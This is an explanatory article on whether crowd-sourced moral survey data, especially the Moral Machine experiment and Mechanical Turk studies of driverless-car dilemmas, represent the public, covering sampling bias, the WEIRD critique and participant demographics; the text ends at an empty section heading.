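# How Representative Are Crowd-Sourced Moral Preferences? The Moral Machine, Mechanical Turk and Cross-Cultural Data in Machine Ethics

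## What it means for moral survey data to represent people

Crowd-sourced moral preferences are judgments about right and wrong that researchers gather from large numbers of ordinary people, mostly over the internet. Respondents may be curious visitors to a website, members of a survey panel, or workers who earn a small sum per task. Researchers use the answers to describe what "the public" wants machines to do, and engineers use them to train AI systems or check their outputs against human judgment. Whether the answers are suitable for these uses depends on who gave them and what the questions measured.

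### Why machine ethics turned to surveys

The work belongs to machine ethics, a mix of computer science and moral philosophy. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes the field's main task as designing machines that can act ethically on their own. The philosopher James Moor pointed out that an assembly-line robot has moral effects simply by putting someone out of a job, and that an autopilot has safety built into its design without any moral reasoning. Explicit ethical agents, his term for machines that use moral premises when they decide, raise a harder problem because somebody has to supply the premises.

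A programmer can work top-down, by writing a moral theory into the software, or bottom-up, by letting the system learn from cases that people have already judged. Both approaches give designers a reason to consult public opinion. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, so a top-down designer needs some other reason for choosing one, and a bottom-up designer needs a large supply of judged cases. Some authors conclude that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about the right act. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that holding back is also a moral choice, and that it gives up possible benefits, such as fewer traffic accidents with autonomous cars. If such machines will be built anyway, designers will at least want to know what people would accept, and a survey is an inexpensive way to find out. *What should AI see?* (2022), a paper on public opinion and machine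 perception, treats surveys as one way to bring the wider public into the discussion, but cautions that people's intuitions do not settle what ought to be done.

The standard test case comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who in 1967 imagined a runaway tram heading for five workers. The driver can steer onto another track, where the tram will kill one. In surveys, about 90% of people say they would turn the tram. In a driverless version, a car's brakes fail as it nears a crossing, and it will kill a child if it keeps to its lane or an old woman if it swerves. A human driver would have to react in a fraction of a second, without a policy, but a manufacturer could decide in advance what every car it sells should do. That is why the question attracted researchers. One project, the Moral Machine website, put dilemmas like this one to millions of visitors. Many engineers think the exercise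 is misguided and would rather have the car drive slowly enough to stop.

### Four ways to miss one respondent

Suppose a woman called Ruth is 79, has no internet connection, no longer drives, and crosses a main road on foot to reach the shops. She thinks a self-driving car should keep to its lane whoever is in its way, because nobody should program it to consider people's ages. How could a survey miss her opinion?

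The simplest way for a survey to fail to represent Ruth is never to reach her. She isn't online, so an online survey misses her, which survey researchers call a failure of coverage. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013), in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, written for the American pollsters' association, prefer the term "exclusion bias" when the sample consists of volunteers, because the vast majority of the population probably had no chance of being included. Survey firms can spend money to reach some of these people. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, describe a panel run by the firm Ipsos, which recruits by post from a list of addresses and gives tablets and internet access to the roughly 5% of members who have no internet at home. Missing Ruth alone does no harm, but the results will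 be skewed if people without the internet, as a group, would have answered differently.

Even if Ruth is given a tablet, she may find the question ghoulish and not answer it. Baker and colleagues note that surveys of volunteer panels often get answers from fewer than one in ten of the members they invite. A low response makes a survey less precise, but it produces bias only when people's decision to answer is related to the answer they would give. This is called self-selection. For example, imagine that opinion divides evenly on whether the car should swerve to save the child, and a firm invites 1,000 people to answer. A fifth of those in favour of swerving reply, but only a tenth of those against, many of whom share Ruth's distaste. The firm receives 100 answers for swerving and 50 against, so it reports two-thirds support when the true figure is half.

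Even if Ruth does take part, she has forty of these crashes to judge, and by the twentieth she may be tapping at random. Random tapping pulls every result towards an even split. If 80% of attentive people would save the child, and a fifth of all respondents tap at random, the survey will show 74%. That error may be small for a single headline number, but a group that pays less attention will also seem more divided than it is, and an analyst may mistake that for a moral difference between groups. False answers are worse because they lean in one direction, as when Ruth chooses to save the child because her grandson is watching.

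Finally, suppose Ruth answers alone, carefully and honestly. The screen offers two buttons, and she picks the one that keeps the car in its lane. The data file records a vote for sparing the old woman over the child, which is not her opinion. She objects to the comparison, but a forced choice (a question that allows only the listed outcomes) gives her no way to say so. If researchers swap the two pedestrians' places at random across thousands of respondents, they can distinguish a general preference for staying in lane from a preference for sparing the old. But they cannot count the people who wanted the car to ignore age unless they offer that as an answer.

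Each repair fixes only its own problem, so a survey that fails to reach some people and also has a bad question needs both the tablet and a better question.

### Kinds of sample, and what size can do

In a probability sample, every member of the target population (the people the study is meant to describe) has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The textbook method is to draw household addresses at random, then a person within each household. Because the researchers set these chances, they can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the true value for the population. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to take part, and nobody knows how likely each person was to be included. A quota sample, which firms often sell as "representative", is an opt-in sample that the researchers fill until it matches the population on a few traits, such as age and sex.

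The problem with calling a sample "representative" is old. Baker and colleagues recall the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 discussion of an Italian sample whose designers had chosen areas so that the sample would match the whole country on seven characteristics. It matched well on those seven but often poorly on others. Similarly, a moral survey can include the right number of women over 70, but the ones who like filling in online surveys may not represent other women their age.

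American election pollsters learned both lessons from public failures. The magazine *Literary Digest* had picked the winner in every election since 1920, but in 1936 it sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots, got 2.3 million back, and named the wrong winner, while George Gallup's quota poll got it right. The *Digest*'s earlier record shows that a biased method can look sound for years if the bias happens not to change the predicted winner. In 1948, Gallup and the two other leading pollsters all used quotas and named the wrong winner, partly because their interviewers had tended to choose better-off and better-educated people within each quota.

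The 2.3 million ballots didn't help because a larger sample reduces random error, which comes from chance in who is sampled, but not bias. For an evenly split question, a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, and a random sample of 250,000 has one of about 0.2. If the firm that found two-thirds support for swerving had invited 10 million people instead of 1,000, it would have received 1.5 million answers and still found two-thirds support. It would have reported a margin of error below a tenth of a point, even though its estimate was wrong by almost 17 points.

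Bradley and colleagues found this problem in real data. In early 2021 a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had received a first Covid-19 vaccination. By May its estimate was 17 percentage points above the official count, while the Ipsos panel, with about 1,000 responses a week, was off by about 4. Using a formula that converts bias into lost sample size, they calculated that in April the Facebook survey was no more informative than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. Bias can also distort comparisons, which are often assumed to hold even when the levels are wrong. In March the survey's ranking of US states by vaccination rate agreed only weakly with the official ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, so comparisons can survive bias, but nobody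 could have known whether the ranking was reliable in a given month without the official figures.

Moral survey results are hard to check against outside records. Health authorities count vaccinations and election officials count votes, but there is no official count of how many people would swerve. Baker and colleagues accept that opt-in samples have often done well in election polling but find the evidence less clear elsewhere. Moral dilemmas differ sharply from elections in this respect, because researchers have no known result against which to calibrate their methods.

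Probability samples have problems too. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, warns that low response can reintroduce the selection bias that random selection was meant to remove, and Brick (2014) asks whether a survey with poor coverage and heavy non-response should still be called a probability sample. With a random draw, though, researchers know whom they tried to reach and can see who is missing.

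### Represent whom?

A sample can only be representative of a particular population. If 1,000 people chosen at random from a register of new-car buyers all answered a survey, they would be an excellent sample of new-car buyers but a poor sample of pedestrians. A researcher studying driverless cars might have at least four populations in mind.

There is a practical reason to survey the people who would buy self-driving cars. If they refuse a car that might sacrifice its passengers, nobody will own one, and whatever safety the cars would have brought is lost. But buyers ride inside the car, and the question is often whether to protect the people inside or those outside, so a survey of buyers alone would include only people with a personal interest in protecting passengers.

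Road users bear the risk, which seems the better reason for having a say. They include cyclists, foreign visitors and Ruth, as well as children, whom surveys of adults leave out even though a child's death is one of the possible outcomes in the crossing question. It is also unclear whether each road user should count once or in proportion to the danger they face. A man who walks along a highway to work every day has more at stake than someone who goes out once a week.

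Citizens are the natural choice if the question is what the law should permit, because the government that licenses the cars is accountable to them. They are also the easiest to sample properly, since most rich countries have address lists or registers to draw from. But sampling only citizens excludes other residents, who cross the same roads.

The population to represent is all of humanity when a company wants to sell the same software everywhere, or when a researcher claims to have found what "people" think. No list of everyone exists from which to draw a sample. Counting each person once would give India and China together about a third of the total weight, while counting each country once would give Iceland as much weight as either. *What should AI see?* warns that following each region's intuitions may lead to moral relativism, and that following whatever the majority shares may lead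 to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities.

Choosing among these four means deciding who should have a say, and statistics can't determine that. Researchers make this choice whether or not they mention it, often by reporting the views of whoever took part as what people prefer.

### The WEIRD critique

Researchers who run dilemmas as experiments have a reply to much of this. They may be trying to measure how randomly changing one feature of the crash, such as the pedestrian's age, affects people's answers, rather than to estimate what share of the public would swerve. Random assignment makes the measured effect trustworthy for the people who took part. Baker and colleagues explain that applying it to anyone else requires assuming either that selection hardly affects the mental process in question or that it distorts answers to both versions of the question by about the same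 amount. They cite the best-known critique of psychology's samples against the first assumption and consider the grounds for the second "often unclear".

That critique comes from *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), which coined the label WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. An earlier analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology, covering 2003 to 2007, had found that 96% of the samples came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. A randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to be a research subject as a randomly chosen person from outside the West. The paper also argues that WEIRD people are frequent outliers, which makes them among the worst single populations to study.

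They argued this by comparing industrialised societies with small-scale ones, Westerners with other industrialised populations, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans with other Americans. Some of the evidence comes from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Researchers in the 1960s found that American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while the illusion did not affect San foragers of the Kalahari. Other evidence comes from the Dictator Game, in which one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give an anonymous stranger. American adults gave nearly twice as much as Hadza foragers in Tanzania or Tsimane villagers in Bolivia.

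The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning on a scale that ends in abstract principles of justice and individual rights. An analysis of data from 27 countries found this highest level of reasoning in every urban Western sample but in none of the small-scale societies. Even professors at Kuwait University scored below typical Western adults. The scale may measure closeness to Western political ideals rather than moral development, since its top level resembles a Western constitution. Other studies found that people outside the West, and religious conservatives within it, also judge acts by duties to the community and by purity or holiness, whereas the typical Western subject relies mainly on harm and fairness. Someone who believes the young owe deference to the old has a view on the crossing question that has little to do with the years of life lost.

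Henrich and colleagues based their claim that WEIRD people are outliers on whatever comparative studies existed, and they had only scattered ones comparing Americans with other Westerners. They also list a fair number of similarities between populations and expect to find more. In one set of experiments, populations differed sharply in whether they punished generous players, but not in how willing they were to punish free-riders once the researchers allowed for age, sex and other background. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that researchers recruit too narrowly but doubt that the economic games reveal deep psychological differences, because players in different places may have understood the situation differently. This is Ruth's last problem on the scale of whole societies. It weakens the claim that WEIRD people are outliers more than the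 claim that researchers have studied too few other people.

The critique also applies more strongly to some target populations than to others. A study of what American car buyers want can ignore the Hadza, but a study of what humanity wants has to include them. Recruiting from many countries does not solve the problem, because moral views also differ within countries. University-educated Americans reason about morality almost entirely in terms of individual autonomy, while other Americans also appeal to community and divinity. A website could draw visitors from every country and still collect mainly the views of the educated and well connected in each.

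## The Moral Machine website: design, participants and worldwide results

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened the Moral Machine website on 23 June 2016 to accompany a paper on driverless cars that three of them published in *Science* that day. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the site crashed after thirty minutes. It reached the front page of Reddit, a large discussion site, twice in early October and went viral several more times after that. People filmed themselves playing it for reaction videos.

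Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million people from 233 countries, dependencies and territories had made by 20 December 2017. The site was in English only until November 2016, so the October rush came before any translations, and it eventually offered ten languages. The site kept running after the study, and Rahwan, in *Moral Machine (2018-2020)*, puts the later total at over 100 million decisions.

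The Moral Machine's participants were an opt-in sample, and the team never claimed otherwise. Rahwan (2018), in the *Reporting Summary*, a form that accompanies the published study, describes them as internet users who chose to visit the website.

### A visit, step by step

A visitor to the main part of the site saw two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and skull icons marked the characters who would die. The question was "What should the self-driving car do?" The visitor could open a written description of each outcome before clicking on one. A short animation, meant to clear the mind, played before the next dilemma.

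A session had 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas tested each of six attributes of the characters: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The software filled each side with one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In an age dilemma, both sides had the same number of characters, and each character faced an older or younger counterpart of the same sex, such as a boy facing a man. In a number dilemma, one side had the same characters as the other, plus extra ones. The remaining dilemma used random characters in random numbers. The order of all 13 varied from session to session.

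The software also randomised three features of the scene in every dilemma: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether both groups were on foot or one was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, illegally or without any signal. When one group was inside the car, saving the pedestrians meant hitting a concrete barrier. These three features and the six character attributes make up the study's nine attributes. They combine into roughly 26 million possible scenes, so a visitor would almost never see the same one twice.

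At the end of a session, visitors saw the character they had spared most often and the one they had sacrificed most often. They also saw how much each of the nine attributes had mattered in their choices, compared with the average for earlier visitors, and could share this summary with friends. Just before or after seeing the summary, they could choose to fill in a survey about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. They could then play again. Visitors made about 17 decisions on average, so some played more than one session, while others left partway through.

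The shareable summary helps explain why the survey attracted so many people, but it also gave them an audience. Visitors who planned to post their results, or who were filming, had a reason to choose whatever looked kind or funny, as Ruth did with her grandson watching.

### From clicks to a number

Two scenes usually differ in several ways at once, so a single choice does not show why the visitor made it. If a visitor saves a girl who is crossing legally and kills an old woman who is jaywalking, either age or the law could explain the choice. To separate such factors, the team used conjoint analysis, which political scientists use when they ask people to choose between imaginary candidates. Because the software assigned the attributes at random, jaywalking and the other features should appear about equally often among the younger and older groups, so their effects cancel out over many choices.

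The result for each attribute is an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that visitors spare a group when one attribute of that group changes, averaged over the other attributes. For age:

AMCE = average over all settings of [P(spare the group if it is younger) − P(spare the group if it is older)]

The AMCE runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the attribute makes no difference on average.

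To see how this works, suppose that visitors make 400 choices between a younger and an older group, all of them on foot. In 200 of these there is no crossing signal, and visitors spare the younger group 160 times. In another 100 the younger group has a green light and the older group a red one, and visitors spare the younger group 90 times. In the last 100 the lights are the other way round, and visitors spare the younger group only 40 times. These invented figures give the following shares:

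| Signal facing the group | Spared if younger | Spared if older | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Green | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Red | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The average of the three differences is 0.40, which is the AMCE for age. The same table gives an AMCE of 0.50 for obeying the law, because the probability of being spared is 0.50 higher on green than on red for both younger and older groups.

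An AMCE can be clearly positive even if most people would choose the other way in some situations. In the example, visitors who saw young jaywalkers facing law-abiding older people spared the older group 60 times out of 100. The AMCE also depends on how much weight each situation gets. Counting all 400 choices equally, without regard to the signal, would give 0.45 instead of 0.40, because half of the scenes had no signal. The real site also showed scenes without a signal more often, and Awad and colleagues adjusted for this in their analysis because the mix they had chosen did not reflect real roads, although an equal mix doesn't either.

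The method relies on three assumptions, and the team checked each of them. The first is that a visitor's answer to a dilemma does not depend on the dilemmas that came before it. The researchers calculated every effect separately for each position in the sequence, from first to thirteenth, and found very similar results. The second is that an outcome's position on the screen makes no difference. The effects were similar for outcomes on the left and on the right, and the small differences did not change the direction of any preference. The third is that the software assigned the attributes at random, as intended. The proportions in the data almost matched the planned ones, and using either set as weights gave nearly the same results.

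Returning visitors had already seen how their choices compared with everyone else's and might have adjusted later ones, so the team repeated the analysis using only each person's first complete session. The results barely changed. Visitors who opened the written descriptions showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures. Awad and colleagues take this to mean that the pictures were sometimes unclear and that the published effects may be underestimates. But visitors chose whether to read the descriptions, and those who did may have been paying more attention.

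These checks are good evidence that the effects are real among the people who played, but none of them included people who did not play.

### Worldwide results

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and younger characters over older ones. They then preferred, in descending order of strength, to spare people crossing legally over jaywalkers, executives over homeless people, the fit over the large, females over males, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest of the nine preferences was for letting the car stay on course. Awad and colleagues suggest the top three as possible building blocks for machine ethics, but the preference for sparing the young conflicts with Germany's 2017 guidelines on automated driving, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features.

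The AMCE for age, the difference between the probability of sparing the younger side and that of sparing the older side, was 0.49. Each age dilemma spares one side and kills the other, so the two probabilities add up to one. Visitors therefore spared the younger side in about 75% of their choices and the older side in about 25%. The figure does not mean that 49% of people want cars to save the young, or that the public values a young life 49% more than an old one.

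The figure also doesn't show how the choices were spread across people. The AMCE would be about 0.49 if every visitor spared the younger side three times out of four. It would also be 0.49 if 49% of visitors always spared the younger side and the other 51% ignored age and decided on something else, such as who had the green light. In the second case, a small majority would agree with Ruth that age should not count, but the site did not offer that as an answer.

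Ruth's rule, that the car should always keep to its lane, was probably rare among visitors. The AMCE for staying on course was only 0.06, which means that 53% of choices were for staying and 47% for swerving. If strict lane-keepers had made a tenth of the choices and the other visitors had shown no leaning, the AMCE would have been 0.10. A share that large would be consistent with 0.06 only if the other visitors preferred to swerve.

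The labels "young" and "elderly" are also imprecise. The age dilemmas included children against adults, adults against elderly people, and children against elderly people. The 0.49 figure covers all three pairings, so it does not measure how strongly visitors preferred a child to an elderly person.

The researchers also measured how visitors treated each character, using the random dilemmas in which that character stood alone on one side. Visitors were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, in that order, and were less likely to spare the criminal than the dog. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than that of an adult man or woman, while a cat's was 0.16 lower. These effects are small compared with 0.49, probably because a lone character could face as many as five others, and visitors strongly preferred to save more lives.

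The order of the nine attributes depends partly on which scenes the designers chose to show. In the data behind the main results, an age dilemma always set younger characters against older ones, and a sex dilemma always set females against males. The team later added a few scenes with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the analysis. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such scenes equal weight would halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species. The effects of legality, of being on foot and of staying on course would grow, while the effect of number would stay the same. The AMCE for age would then be about 0.25, even with no change in participants' preferences. This makes it risky to treat the ranking as a list of what matters most to people.

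The worldwide results needed fewer responses than the team's argument suggests. The team said it needed such a large sample because there were millions of possible scenes, but estimating an average over scenes does not require people to judge every one. The age effect had a standard error (a measure of random error) of 0.0008. With 1,000 people each judging one age dilemma, it would have been about 0.03, which is precise enough to show a strong preference. The large sample was more useful for comparing countries and studying individual characters. As with the *Literary Digest* poll, the extra responses could not correct for who had chosen to answer.

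The scenes were also simpler than real accidents. Visitors knew for certain who each character was and who would die, whereas a real car would have to work with probabilities. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this was unrealistic and say it kept the project manageable.

### Who took part

Most people who described themselves were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. About 70% were male and 28% female. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) reused the survey data to compare human answers with those of language models, and found that most respondents were under 30. They describe the education levels as well distributed, which differs somewhat from the original team's account.

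These figures cover only a minority of visitors. The main analysis of personal traits uses the 492,921 people who completed the survey, about a fifth of the 2.3 million, and the age and sex of the other four-fifths are unknown. Rahwan gives a larger count of 586,000 people with some demographic information, 27% of them female. The team only added the survey in October 2016, so it missed anyone who had played during the first four months and never came back. After that, it reached only those who finished a session and agreed to answer more questions. Respondents had therefore selected themselves twice, by visiting the site and by filling in the survey.

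The team excluded anyone who gave an age above 75 from analyses that involved age, so Ruth, who is 79, would be missing from these figures even if someone had lent her a laptop and she had filled in every box.

To check whether the survey takers were unusual, the researchers compared their moral choices with those in the full dataset. All nine preferences had the same direction and rank order in both, and their sizes were similar. It is therefore reasonable to use the survey takers to study moral preferences on the site. The similarity does not show that the visitors who skipped the survey were also 70% male, because groups with quite different shares of men can give similar averages if men and women answer similarly.

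### Differences between groups of visitors

Awad and colleagues estimated how each of six traits affected visitors' choices while holding the other five constant, because the traits were correlated. For example, the women in the sample tended to be younger than the men. The team reports that all the effects were below 0.1 and concludes that none was sizeable. Sex and religiosity had the most notable effects.

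The published article gives these effects in the wrong unit. It states that men were "0.06% less inclined to spare females" than women were, and that people one standard deviation more religious were 0.09% more inclined to spare humans over pets. The manuscript by Awad and colleagues, which the university released separately, gives the first figure as "0.06 percentage point", so the wording changed before publication but the mistake remained. According to the supplement, the researchers coded each choice as 1 if the visitor chose the generally preferred option and 0 if not. On that scale, 0.06 is a difference of 6 percentage points, a hundred times larger than the article states.

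With the units corrected, "below 0.1" means less than 10 percentage points, and some of the effects are large enough to matter. A person one standard deviation more religious was 9 points more likely to spare humans over pets, and men were 9 points more likely than women to do so. The manuscript also reports effects of religiosity that the published article leaves out: more religious visitors were 8 points less likely to favour people crossing legally, 6 points more likely to spare pedestrians and 6 points less likely to spare the fit. Awad and colleagues call such variation theoretically important but not essential for policymakers. That conclusion is more debatable for differences of 6 to 9 points than it would be for fractions of a percent, at least where the overall preference is weak.

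Even so, a gap of 6 points is small enough that a different mix of visitors could go unnoticed. It equals 0.12 on the AMCE scale, because each choice added to one side is also taken away from the other. If half of the visitors who skipped the survey were women, instead of 28%, their AMCE for sparing females would be higher by less than 0.03, so the team's comparison of survey takers with the full data could easily have looked just as reassuring.

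The researchers split the survey takers into two contrasting groups on each trait, such as people earning less than $10,000 a year and people earning more than $80,000, or the most and least religious quarters. The more robust finding is that all nine preferences had the same direction in all twelve groups. Women favoured female characters more strongly than men did, for instance, but men favoured them too. Kim and colleagues found the same consistency in the survey data, with the largest differences between age groups and between the sexes.

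This is useful evidence against the worry that the worldwide results were just the views of young men. Giving more weight to the women in the sample would change the size of a preference but not its direction, and most effects barely changed when the team reweighted its American respondents to match census figures. But Kim and colleagues, who set their age groups by the quartiles of the survey data, counted people as older from the age of 32. The finding that older visitors also preferred to save the young therefore comes largely from people in their thirties and forties, not from people near the age of the elderly characters. The comparisons also cover only one trait at a time, so people who are poor, religious and over 60, for example, could still differ.

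### The early-adopter defence

Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat their data as conclusive, because the sample may not be representative. But they add that the sample is arguably close to the internet-connected, "tech-savvy" people who are interested in driverless cars and more likely to be early adopters. If so, the skew matters less, because the sample would reasonably match a different but still important population.

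The team offers no data on adoption to support this argument. It has some appeal, because people who click on a game about driverless cars are probably more interested in them than average, and the first customers could decide whether the technology succeeds. But accepting the sample as it stands means assuming that only 28% of early adopters are women, which Awad and colleagues concede in the supplement is "hard to validate". The survey included four questions about attitudes to machine intelligence, which might at least have shown whether visitors were enthusiasts, but the study did not use the answers.

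From what is known about the visitors, they only partly fit the description of likely early buyers of driverless cars. Many came because a link was popular on Reddit or a friend had shared a result, which suggests more curiosity about the game than interest in owning such a car. They were also very young. Kim and colleagues' younger group, the bottom quarter of survey takers by age, was aged 18 to 21, and a student of that age is unlikely to be among the first to buy a driverless car, even if fascinated by the technology. For the defence to hold, early buyers would also have to be spread across the world in similar proportions to the visitors, more of whom came from countries such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France than from others. The researchers accept that treating this country mix as representative is open to criticism, but they say the same of giving every country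 equal weight or weighting countries by population.

They also point out that their sample is less biased than those in most laboratory and online psychology studies. The comparison is fair, and their co-author Joseph Henrich co-wrote the WEIRD critique of those samples. But a sample can be less biased than a group of American undergraduates and still not represent car buyers or any other population.

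The study's stated aim was to measure what society expects of driverless cars, and its introduction refers to how "citizens" would want them to behave. If the sample represents early adopters, the results describe a much smaller group, with a car buyer's interest in protecting passengers. The team has since made more modest claims. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they call the proper role of crowdsourced ethics "modest yet valuable" and say that it needs responsible oversight. In the manuscript of the original study, they had already said they hoped governments would organise their own public consultations, which could include people like Ruth.

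## Surveys of paid online workers

Many of the moral judgments used in machine ethics come from people paid to answer surveys. For most of two decades, researchers recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The *Science* paper that the Moral Machine website accompanied relied entirely on MTurk workers. Paying people has an advantage over relying on a viral game, because workers don't need an interest in driverless cars to take part and have no results to show their friends. But the sample is limited to people who find the work worth doing, and some of them want to finish with as little effort as possible.

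### How Mechanical Turk worked

Amazon opened MTurk in 2005 and announced in August 2026 that it would close the service permanently on 30 September, as Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) reported. Workers had about a month's notice. Their answers remain in many published studies.

Amazon's *Participation Agreement* calls people who post tasks "requesters" and people who perform them "workers", and it requires both to be at least 18. Each step of a survey influenced who ended up in the data. A researcher posted a short description of the survey, the fee and the number of places. Workers browsed the list of tasks, accepted one, submitted their answers and waited for the researcher to approve the work and pay them.

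Tasks were posted publicly, and workers chose which surveys to take. A title that mentioned self-driving cars would have attracted people interested in the subject, so careful researchers used vague titles. Low pay narrowed the group further, because people with better-paid uses for their time had little reason to take part. Most tasks paid a few cents, according to Mint, and a survey that paid 25 cents had to take about two minutes or less to match the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

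Places went to whoever took them first, and the survey closed when all the places were filled. This favoured people who watched the list all day over those who logged in on a Sunday evening. A survey posted on a weekday morning in New York could also fill up before most people in California were awake.

Researchers could also require a minimum approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters had accepted. This was meant to keep careless people out, but *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, which compares six recruitment platforms, explains why it often failed. Universities normally expect researchers to pay everyone who completes a study, however poor the answers, so a careless worker could keep a good rating. A rating also means little after only a few tasks, so some researchers required at least 100 approved tasks as well. That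 rule excluded newcomers, so the remaining respondents were more experienced.

Many academics moved to Prolific, a platform designed for research. It checks participants' identity documents, sets a minimum rate of pay and uses stored profiles to show a study only to people who qualify for it. For a higher price, it will supply a quota sample of the national population, which has the limits that Neyman described in 1934. Prolific's members still sign up by choice, so the platform misses someone like Ruth, who has no internet connection, just as MTurk did.

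### The car people approve of but would not buy

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints it with notes for students. They ran six surveys on MTurk between June and November 2015, with 1,928 US residents who each received 25 cents.

In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger. Most of them (76%) thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. They were less confident that manufacturers would program cars this way. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save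 a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved until it matched the level in the first survey.

In the third survey, people imagined being in the car themselves, in some versions with a family member. On average, they still rated the sacrifice as moral. But when they imagined a relative beside them, the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth, people divided 100 points between different programs. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

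Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is better off if all cars minimise casualties, yet each buyer is tempted to choose a car that doesn't. Governments often deal with such problems by making the cooperative choice compulsory, so the last two surveys covered regulation. Average support for a legal requirement to sacrifice passengers stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers conclude that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer cars for long enough.

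In a brief discussion of their sample, Bonnefon and colleagues write that studies in experimental ethics rely largely on MTurk, with robust results, although the workers are "not necessarily representative of the U.S. population". They rule out the worry that workers had seen the questions before, because no published MTurk study had used them. They found that younger people and men were more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, and adjusted for age and sex in their analyses. They discarded the roughly 10% of people who could not answer an easy question about the scene they had just read, such as how many pedestrians were on the road.

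These precautions are reasonable for an experiment, but the paper also draws conclusions about the public. The results section mostly describes what "participants" thought, while the discussion states that "most people seem to disapprove" of regulation. Whether this generalization is justified depends on how the workers differed from other Americans and which findings those differences could change.

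### Who the workers were

Berinsky, Huber and Lenz (2012), in *Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research*, compared American MTurk workers with respondents to established surveys. The workers were more varied than the students and local volunteers researchers had often used, but they were younger, less religious and more liberal than Americans as a whole. They tended to be well educated, and very few were old. In these respects they resembled the visitors to the Moral Machine, although the imbalance between men and women was much smaller among the workers.

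These traits could all affect answers about crashes. The Moral Machine team found that religious visitors differed from others on several of the nine attributes, and Bonnefon and colleagues found that age was related to enthusiasm for self-driving cars. A sample with few churchgoers and hardly anyone over 70 therefore gives a poor estimate of how many Americans approve of a particular rule, even if every worker answers honestly.

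The pool of workers was also much smaller than it looked. According to Mint, Amazon counted more than 500,000 workers at one point. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated that over 100,000 were available, about three-quarters of them in the United States, and that around 2,000 were active at any given moment. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, reached that figure with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. If a laboratory has surveyed 1,000 workers and 200 of them turn up in its next survey of 1,000, the first group probably made up about a fifth of the pool, so the pool holds about 5,000. The real calculation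 also has to allow for workers joining and leaving, and for some being much more likely to be sampled than others.

Studies on Mechanical Turk most easily recruited the very active workers. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, combined the records of many studies and found that the busiest tenth of workers had supplied 41% of the responses. Ten MTurk papers with similar results may therefore have surveyed the same people repeatedly. Such professional respondents are also a problem in other panels that anyone can join. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that they may differ from other people, and that members of probability panels tend to take fewer surveys.

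Busy workers had also seen the classic experiments before. Many of the workers Chandler and colleagues questioned had already taken part in well-known ones, including the trolley problem. Someone who has seen the trolley problem several times may remember their earlier answer or have read about what the experiment is meant to show. In a later study, *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Chandler and other colleagues had people complete the same 12 experiments twice, between a few days and a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time.

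Bonnefon and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this problem by writing new questions. But a dilemma about one passenger and ten pedestrians clearly resembles the trolley problem, and workers who knew that problem could apply a view they had already formed.

### Levels and effects

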